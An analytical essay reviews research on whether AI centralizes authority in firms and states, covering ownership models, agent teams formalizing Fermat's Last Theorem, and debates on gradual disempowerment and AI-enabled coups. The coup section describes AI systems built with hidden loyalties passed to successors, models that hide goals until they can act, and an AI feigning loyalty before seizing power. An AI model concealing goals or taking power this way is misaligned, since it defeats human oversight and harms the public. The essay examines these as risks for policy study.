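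In September 2025, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still listed how AI adoption affects who holds authority as a question for future research. An experiment could answer part of it. A bank could give an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its branches, then compare which loans the two groups approve without asking head office. Random choice would avoid the old problem that decentralized organizations may buy different software. The experiment would have to run for a long time, because a bank may need years to decide that it can do without regional managers or wants more of them. It also couldn't show what happens to the bank's competitors.

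### The call center and the ownership of know-how

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a well-known study of customer-support workers who were given an AI assistant, is more informative about knowledge than about authority. The assistant spread the practices of skilled workers to novices. Some of what a skilled worker knows, such as how to calm an angry customer, is tacit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the study as a case of software extracting such knowledge from records of experts at work.

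By Simon's definition, this probably moves decisions down, because a novice who can settle a difficult complaint doesn't need to pass it to a supervisor. But it also changes who controls the knowledge the novice uses.

Suppose a skilled agent resolves ten problems an hour and a novice resolves six. If the skilled agent quits and a novice takes over, the company loses four problems an hour. Then the company gives everyone an AI assistant trained on the skilled agent's calls, and novices resolve nine. If the skilled agent quits now, the company loses only one problem an hour, so the agent has much less leverage in asking for a raise. The novices have gained ability but not much leverage, because they may lose the ability if they leave and the software stays behind.

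Brynjolfsson and Hitzig explain why this matters with the example of a franchise café. A manager who owns the shop and its ovens has a good reason to learn what the neighborhood likes to eat, because she can profit from that knowledge even if she falls out with headquarters. If headquarters owns the shop, she has less reason to learn, but headquarters still needs what she knows. Once software has recorded her knowledge, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the shop, and the manager may see little reason to learn anything new. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the gains from coordinating many cafés could still make central ownership more efficient. They add that software could also make headquarters' expertise in buying and planning available to every café, in which case independent owners might do better than before.

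The company that employs the skilled agents may not end up controlling their know-how either. If it rents the assistant, its contract determines whether the supplier can use the recorded calls to improve the product it sells to other customers. If the contract allows this, the supplier could sell one company's best practices to its competitors, and the agents who developed them would get nothing unless they had negotiated for it.

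### Agents in AI laboratories

AI companies were among the first to give large amounts of work to agents, so they may offer an early look at what other organizations will do. But they want to sell the agents, and their accounts are mostly about their own successes.

In 2026 Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether the company's model Claude could make progress on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had been working since 2024 to write out the known proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude finished the job in 11 days, working largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Martin (2026) explains in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of agents did this work.

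Peng can't have approved each step. Even working ten hours a day, he would have had about 13 seconds for each theorem. He could delegate so much because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before, so nobody had to trust the agents or watch them work. This is an extreme case of Prendergast's argument, with a result that is very hard to fake. A person still has to check that the final theorem is Fermat's and not an easier one.

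In November, Anthropic repeated the project with 1,000 agents, and the run took 30 hours. Imperatrice (2026), in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*, reports that one agent led the other 999 and no human directed them. Comparing the two runs doesn't fairly test how much the extra agents helped, since the second used a newer model and reproduced a proof that already existed. But the second run shows that an agent can also manage other agents. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people setting the strategy while Claude carries out the work. In the proof, people chose the goal, but agents also did much of what a manager would call planning.

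Most programming has no equivalent of Lean, because a program can run without errors and still do something nobody wanted. People have therefore kept a larger role in it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that engineers still had to approve the code that AI wrote. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a human had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

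The 75% and the 88% are compatible because they measure different things. If an engineer asks an agent to fix a fault, rejects its first attempt and accepts the second, AI has written all of the code, but a human has steered the change. The 88% is a better guide to who decides, although "steer or contribute" could mean anything from designing a system to correcting one line. It also doesn't show which humans steered. If junior engineers used to choose their own methods and senior engineers now instruct the agents, decisions have moved from junior to senior engineers without changing the 88%.

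Approval can also become a formality. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an article on the French programming site Developpez, reports on a study in which requests for human review nearly doubled after programmers began using coding agents. Reviews took 49% longer, which cancelled out the time saved in writing the code. The reviewers were apparently still checking the code properly, but a company that wanted to save that time could tell them to hurry. An engineer who approves 40 changes a day instead of 10 can still refuse any of them, but has only a quarter of the time to look for problems in each one.

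### Authority over machines and over people

Directing dozens of agents gives someone a wide span of control in one sense, but it did not give Peng the power to hire, dismiss or promote his colleagues. His employer also owned the model and computers he used, and could take them away. His position is a little like that of the shop managers in the invented grocery chain, who could do much more than before for as long as headquarters allowed it.

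A manager who replaces ten subordinates with a hundred AI agents has a span of control ten times as wide, but authority over ten fewer people. Whether decisions have moved up the hierarchy depends on what the subordinates used to decide. If they followed detailed instructions, hardly any decisions have moved. If they chose their own methods, those choices are now made by the agents, the manager, or whoever at the company sets the limits on what agents may do. The subordinates could also argue with the manager's plan or refuse to carry it out, while an agent will do so only if its developer has trained it to.

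This manager's span of control would fall to zero in a survey that counts only people and rise to a hundred in one that counts agents as subordinates. Researchers will need to count people and agents separately and ask who can change the agents' instructions without the manager's consent.

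## Which mechanisms carry over to advanced AI, and which are new?

Nobody can yet measure the effect of far more capable AI on authority in firms and states, but the mechanisms behind earlier changes give some guidance. Most of them concern knowledge, such as how hard it is for a shop manager to learn what headquarters knows, or for headquarters to learn what the manager knows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig build on this idea in the fullest argument that advanced AI will centralize economic decisions. They consider AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, and ask whether headquarters or local managers should own the assets of a business. Ownership matters because no contract covers everything, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

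### Two cafés and a headquarters

Suppose the franchise in the café example has two cafés. Each manager can work to learn local tastes, and headquarters can work on improvements such as better recipes. No contract can specify this work, so people do it only if they expect a share of what it earns.

The model divides the earnings by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds on joining the business, taken over the six orders in which the three parties could join. In three orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she could earn alone, because the model does not let the managers team up without headquarters. In one order she joins when only headquarters is there, and in two she joins last. Her reward for extra effort is therefore half of what that effort would earn if she worked alone, plus a sixth of what it would earn with only headquarters,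 plus a third of what it would earn with everyone.

Suppose an extra hour of her effort is worth $60 when she and headquarters use only her café. If she owned the café and fell out with headquarters, the hour would still be worth $12. Her local autonomy, α, is the ratio of $12 to $60, or 0.2. If headquarters owns both cafés and runs them together, the hour is worth $120, perhaps because a dish that sells well in one café can go on the menu in the other. The gain from coordination, λ, is the ratio of $120 to $60, or 2.

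If she owns her café, she gets a sixth of $60 plus half of $12, or $16. If headquarters owns it, she gets a sixth of $120, or $20, and nothing for working alone. The remaining third is the same in both cases. She therefore has more reason to study the neighborhood when she does not own the café. In general this is true when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α.

With α at 0.2, the threshold is 1.6. Central ownership also gives headquarters more reason to invest, so above the threshold it is better for the business as a whole. Below the threshold, managers make less effort under central ownership and headquarters makes more, so central ownership is still better if headquarters' effort matters enough.

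This assumes that headquarters can use what the managers know. If that knowledge stays in a manager's head, as Hayek thought it often must, her café is useless without her. Owning a second café then adds nothing to what she and headquarters can do together, so her hour is worth $60 to them instead of $120. Under central ownership she gets a sixth of that, or $10, compared with $16 if she owns the café, so local ownership is better in the model.

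Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to remove much of this obstacle by recording what managers know. AI can also find patterns nobody knew about, for example in fraud detection, and headquarters doesn't have to get these from local managers.

### How many cafés can headquarters handle?

Even a headquarters with every record may have too little time to use them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that people consciously process as little as 60 bits of information a second. They extend the model to *N* similar cafés, of which headquarters can handle only *K*. Central ownership is then better if

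λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

The table gives the threshold for ten cafés:

| Cafés headquarters can handle | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

In the middle column, a headquarters that can handle two cafés needs coordination to make effort more than six times as valuable. One that can handle all ten needs coordination to make effort only about a quarter more valuable. If AI raises *K*, many more businesses will pass the test.

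The fall from 6.2 to 1.2 probably exaggerates the effect. In the model, if headquarters owns a café but cannot handle it, the manager's work with headquarters alone earns nothing. A real headquarters would probably let the other eight cafés carry on as before. The threshold would then fall only from about 2.2 to 1.2. Extra processing power also stops mattering once headquarters can handle every café. After that, the result depends on how much coordination is worth and how well managers could do alone, and AI may change both.

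The model is also about who owns assets, while most studies of centralization are about who makes particular decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less authority for local managers, and they cite evidence about any of these to support their general claim. The program that told Mrs. Fields shops when to bake is evidence about authority, but most of their other evidence is about concentration. For example, they report that private-equity "add-on" deals, in which investors add another business to one they already own, rose from 43% of buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. An investor who buys fifty optometrists' practices has centralized their ownership, but the number of deals would be the same whether the investor then left the optometrists alone or sent them daily targets.

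### When knowledge spreads downwards

The economist Avi Goldfarb, replying in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a lot of tacit knowledge is at headquarters. In a franchise, headquarters staff know about marketing and supply chains, while many local routines are already in a manual. If AI lets the owner of one restaurant forecast demand and manage stock like a large chain, she may not need the chain.

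In the model, this raises α. Suppose AI increases what the manager's hour is worth alone from $12 to $48, which makes α 0.8. For ten cafés, all of which headquarters can handle, the threshold rises from 1.2 to 2.0. AI can therefore make central ownership more attractive by raising *K* and less attractive by raising α. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge may spread too, but they expect the gains from coordination to outweigh this where local units depend heavily on one another.

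Goldfarb replies that coordination does not require a common owner. Platforms such as Shopify and Amazon's marketplace give small sellers payments, logistics and analysis, and the sellers still decide what to sell. But whoever runs the platform can change its terms. Goldfarb expects competition between AI developers to limit this kind of power, so his argument depends on several good models remaining available.

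Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use Altman's prediction of one-person companies worth a billion dollars as an example of centralization, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be an example of radical decentralization. A one-person company is as centralized as a company can be, because there is nobody to delegate to. But if such companies took business from a few giants, the economy would have more independent decision-makers.

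*A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025) predicts that chatbots will even out differences between people that come from what they know. This would help both the shop manager who lacks an executive's expertise and the executive who lacks the shop manager's. In Garicano's model, whether decisions move up or down depends on who benefits more. In the worked example, halving the cost of teaching workers moves decisions down, but halving the cost of a manager as well cancels the change. So even in a model where knowledge is nearly all that matters, the claim that AI makes knowledge cheaper is not enough to predict which way decisions will move.

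### Sudden changes

Firms also have reason to delegate when conditions change quickly. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) found that in the industries the 2008 financial crisis hit hardest, firms that had already given their plant managers more power did better than centralized ones. The crisis can't have caused this delegation, which came first, but the decentralized firms may have had other strengths that helped them.

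Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions may be valuable in times of turbulence or innovation, so they do not expect centralization to rise steadily while firms adopt AI. They mention evidence that small companies did better after recessions and were resilient during the COVID-19 pandemic. However, that evidence is about size rather than centralization, and a small company whose owner approves every purchase is more centralized than many large ones.

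Whether the advantage lasts depends on why decentralized firms had it. If plant managers noticed sooner that orders were falling, headquarters could get the same warning from an AI that reads daily data as it arrives. If the managers were better at judging unprecedented situations, AI might take longer to match them, because models that learn from past data tend to do worst in rare cases. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect that human advantage to shrink as AI learns to generalize from fewer examples.

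Some decisions will stay local for physical reasons. A Mars rover can't wait for instructions from Earth before avoiding a rock, and a drone in combat may have only milliseconds to react. But a machine makes these local decisions, and its owner can be far away. AI could therefore spread decisions across thousands of places without giving more people a say in them.

### Why rulers need other people

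The mechanisms discussed so far affect who knows something, who coordinates the work, or who can act in time. In each case, the person in charge still needs other people to do much of the work. Soviet ministers could not run a factory without its director, which is partly why directors could keep lying to them. This dependence creates an agency problem for those at the top, but it also protects everyone else, because the independence that lets subordinates falsify reports also lets them refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

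Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. People influence a government openly by voting, and less visibly because it needs their taxes, work and military service. A state that needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Dictators need the consent of fewer people, but they still need police who will obey.

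Suppose AI eventually did most of the work and made up most of the security forces, and the government got most of its revenue by taxing AI's owners. Elections could continue, but a government that ignored the result would have much less to lose. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that lets faster AI decide, and governments may fear falling behind rival states. People could become richer while losing influence, which would make the change harder to notice.

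Firms have used computers to replace clerks and watch truck drivers, but no government has yet used them to stop depending on its population. Historical studies of computing therefore provide little direct evidence about what would happen if a government could.

### A coup with very few people

Davidson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a deliberate seizure of power. Today, anyone who wants to stage a coup must persuade soldiers and officials to help, or at least not to interfere. In established democracies, most soldiers are loyal to the country's institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

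The number of people involved in a plot matters even if most of them are willing. Suppose each person who must know about it has a 3% chance of exposing it. If those chances are independent, a plot involving 100 people has about a 5% chance of staying secret, compared with about 86% for a plot involving five. Real conspirators influence one another, so the chances are not independent, but a plot that needs fewer people still generally has fewer ways to fail.

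Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A government might replace staff with AI that puts the leader's orders first. In one of their scenarios, a country buys military robots in a hurry because of tensions with a rival. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first.
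- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company might have its AI systems build successors with a hidden loyalty to him. Each generation could pass this on, until an army bought one. Researchers have already built simple models that hide a goal until they can act on it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials might keep the best AI for planning, persuasion or hacking to themselves, perhaps by saying that it was too dangerous to share.

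A coup would not require a fully automated army. Davidson and colleagues note that some coups have succeeded with a few battalions, when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. But they wrote in April 2025 that all three risks depended on AI far more capable than the systems of the time. The first two also depend on governments and armies giving AI important jobs.

Exclusive access looks hard to keep while open-weight models are only months behind. But companies keep some models private, and if AI greatly speeds up AI research, even a short lead could become a large one. A leader might also be wrong about whom the AI serves. Davidson and colleagues consider a leader who stages a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal and later takes power for itself.

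*Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, focuses more on the dangers of wide access. It predicts that as other models catch up, smaller groups will be able to cause serious political disruption by attacking important digital systems. Davidson and colleagues want companies to share powerful AI with several independent parties so that these can check one another. The two concerns are compatible, since access could go to ten responsible institutions rather than to one person or to everyone, though somebody would have to choose the institutions.

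Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. They want AI to refuse unlawful orders too. This is difficult because a president and a court may disagree about what is lawful during a constitutional crisis, and an army may not want weapons that decide which of them is right.

### Would anyone still invest in people?

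In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies that already have power look after ordinary people because those people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. If AI does the work more cheaply, the first reason disappears.

Suppose a year of school costs a government $10,000 per child and brings in $30,000 more in taxes over the child's life. Even a government that cared only about revenue would pay for it. If AI lowers the child's future earnings and the extra taxes fall to $4,000, that government would close the school. Parents might still want a human teacher, but they would have to pay for one themselves, perhaps without a salary.

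Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse", in which countries with a lot of oil or minerals tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A ruler whose income comes from oil needs a port, a pipeline and some guards, and has little financial reason to educate the rest of the population. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and still needs people to manage it.

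Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If governments came to depend on taxes from AI companies about as much as these two depend on oil, Drago and Laine would see this as a sign that the curse had begun. The share would be easy to measure, but a high share would show only that governments needed their citizens' money less, not that they had begun to neglect them.

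Norway shows that a state can be rich in natural resources and still provide well for its people. Drago and Laine also discuss Congo, but a reader of their series on LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much. Drago and Laine quote a closer comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar income per person from natural resources, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

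Resource income doesn't determine how a government treats its people. But Eibl and Hertog think rulers' policies depend on the threats they see to their rule. If Oman's ruler spent more on his people partly because he feared what they might do, the example is less reassuring for AI, which might give a ruler protection from his people as well as income. Norway was already a working democracy when it found oil, so its voters could demand a share of the money. Existing institutions may therefore matter more than the source of the money, at least while people can still defend those institutions.

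### Would it happen slowly?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a technology, making products with it, and the spread of those products. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control and to spend more and more of their work directing and checking AI.

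Programming at Google supports only part of this. AI came to write most of the company's new code within a few years, which isn't slow, but people at Google DeepMind were still involved in most changes, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Other work may change more slowly, because a hospital or a court can't test a new system just by running it to see whether it crashes.

Slow change would give people time to respond to the threats that Kulveit and colleagues and Drago and Laine describe. It would protect less against coups, because a leader would not need AI to spread through the whole economy. An army or a security service could adopt it years before most of the economy did. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the concentration of power a serious risk of normal technology, so they disagree with the others mainly about whether AI could make human cooperation unnecessary.

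*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That seems right. If a government took 30 years to replace its soldiers with AI, each year's change might look ordinary, but by the end it would have no soldiers who could refuse an order. The slow pace is a reason to expect more chances to stop such a change, but people would still have to act on them.

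### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that gradual scenarios leave out public resistance. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the danger worse but none that limits it. People act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. If enough people expect AI to take their jobs or political influence, they may organize against it long before it is able to do so. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, which could slow AI down, reverse its spread, or lead countries to take different paths.

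Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice the danger and coordinate, but they worry that companies replacing workers would also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. The disagreement is largely about timing. People have the most leverage while employers and governments still need them, which is also when the danger is easiest to dismiss. A strike by workers whom AI can already replace may achieve little, and a conflict could make matters worse if it led a government to automate its police.

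Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi raise a different objection in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They doubt that AI will let leaders replace a bureaucracy with something that just carries out their orders. Officials spend much of their time choosing between goals that have no common scale, such as civilian and military needs in wartime. A leader who has not made these choices cannot give them to a machine as instructions. Officials also adjust to one another without orders from above, and sometimes improve a policy by bending it to fit local conditions.

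Farrell and Shalizi also expect subordinates to keep manipulating the information their superiors see. When Chinese leaders judged provinces by economic growth, local officials learned to make the figures look better. If leaders ask AI to write reports on those officials, the officials can have their staff produce documents that make the AI's reports more flattering. Autocrats also have a problem predicting unrest, because when people are afraid to protest, they produce little of the data an AI would need to learn who might protest next.

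Farrell and Shalizi's doubts about whether models can reason reliably through long tasks look weaker because, a few months later, Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Their point about goals holds up better, because a proof checker can confirm a theorem but can't determine how much food an army should leave for civilians. But a dictator may not care whether the bureaucracy governs well, as long as it obeys. And officials can't mislead AI once it has replaced them. Their evidence is therefore strongest for the period when AI works alongside human officials, which could be long.

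They add that small, cheap models would favor a less centralized economy if they could do much of the work of large ones. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, is less optimistic about the hardware. Hobbyists in the 1970s who disliked IBM's mainframes could hope for small machines, and got them, whereas AI developers make their models more capable by using ever larger data centers. The post describes concentrated power as a possible "default path" that people and legislators can still refuse. Earlier computers also left room for such choices, but this time people and legislators might have less leverage if they wait.

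### The mechanisms compared

In the table, "up" and "down" refer to decisions inside an organization, and the evidence ratings apply to the past effect, not to the forecast for AI.

| Mechanism | Past direction | Strength of evidence | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lower down can find out more | Down, as with ERP | Moderate, with small effects | It can give them an expert's skills as well as facts |
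| Asking headquarters becomes cheaper | Up for plant managers, as with intranets | Weak to moderate | Staff can ask AI instead of a superior, so whoever shapes its answers gains influence |
| Headquarters learns what local managers know | Up in American factories; a similar technology went with decentralization in Switzerland | Moderate, but conflicting | It can record tacit knowledge and handle far more of it at once |
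| Superiors can watch what people do | Up, and away from drivers who owned their trucks | Fairly strong in trucking | It can review every record, where a supervisor had time for only a few |
| Superiors can measure results | Down in theory, but up in American factories | Weak | It makes more results checkable, but also allows targets precise enough to work as orders |
| Machines take over routine work | Down in employment agencies; elsewhere partly to the machines | Mixed | It can also take over work that needs judgement |
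| Those who control computing use it for their own ends | Towards people already in charge | Good for American cities from the 1970s to the 1990s | The company that trains a model also influences what it will do |
| Software costs a lot to write and little to copy | Towards large firms | Fairly good that it helped them, weak that they needed it | Small firms can rent the same model, but large firms can run more copies |
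| Small computers become cheap | Away from central owners, until the cloud | Strong | Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few can afford a large data center |
| Conditions change suddenly | Firms that had moved decisions down did better | Moderate, mainly from one crisis | It can react faster than a distant manager, but may do badly in unfamiliar situations |
| Rulers and owners need many people's cooperation | Limited what those at the top could do | Plausible from history, with little direct testing | It could replace the people who might refuse |
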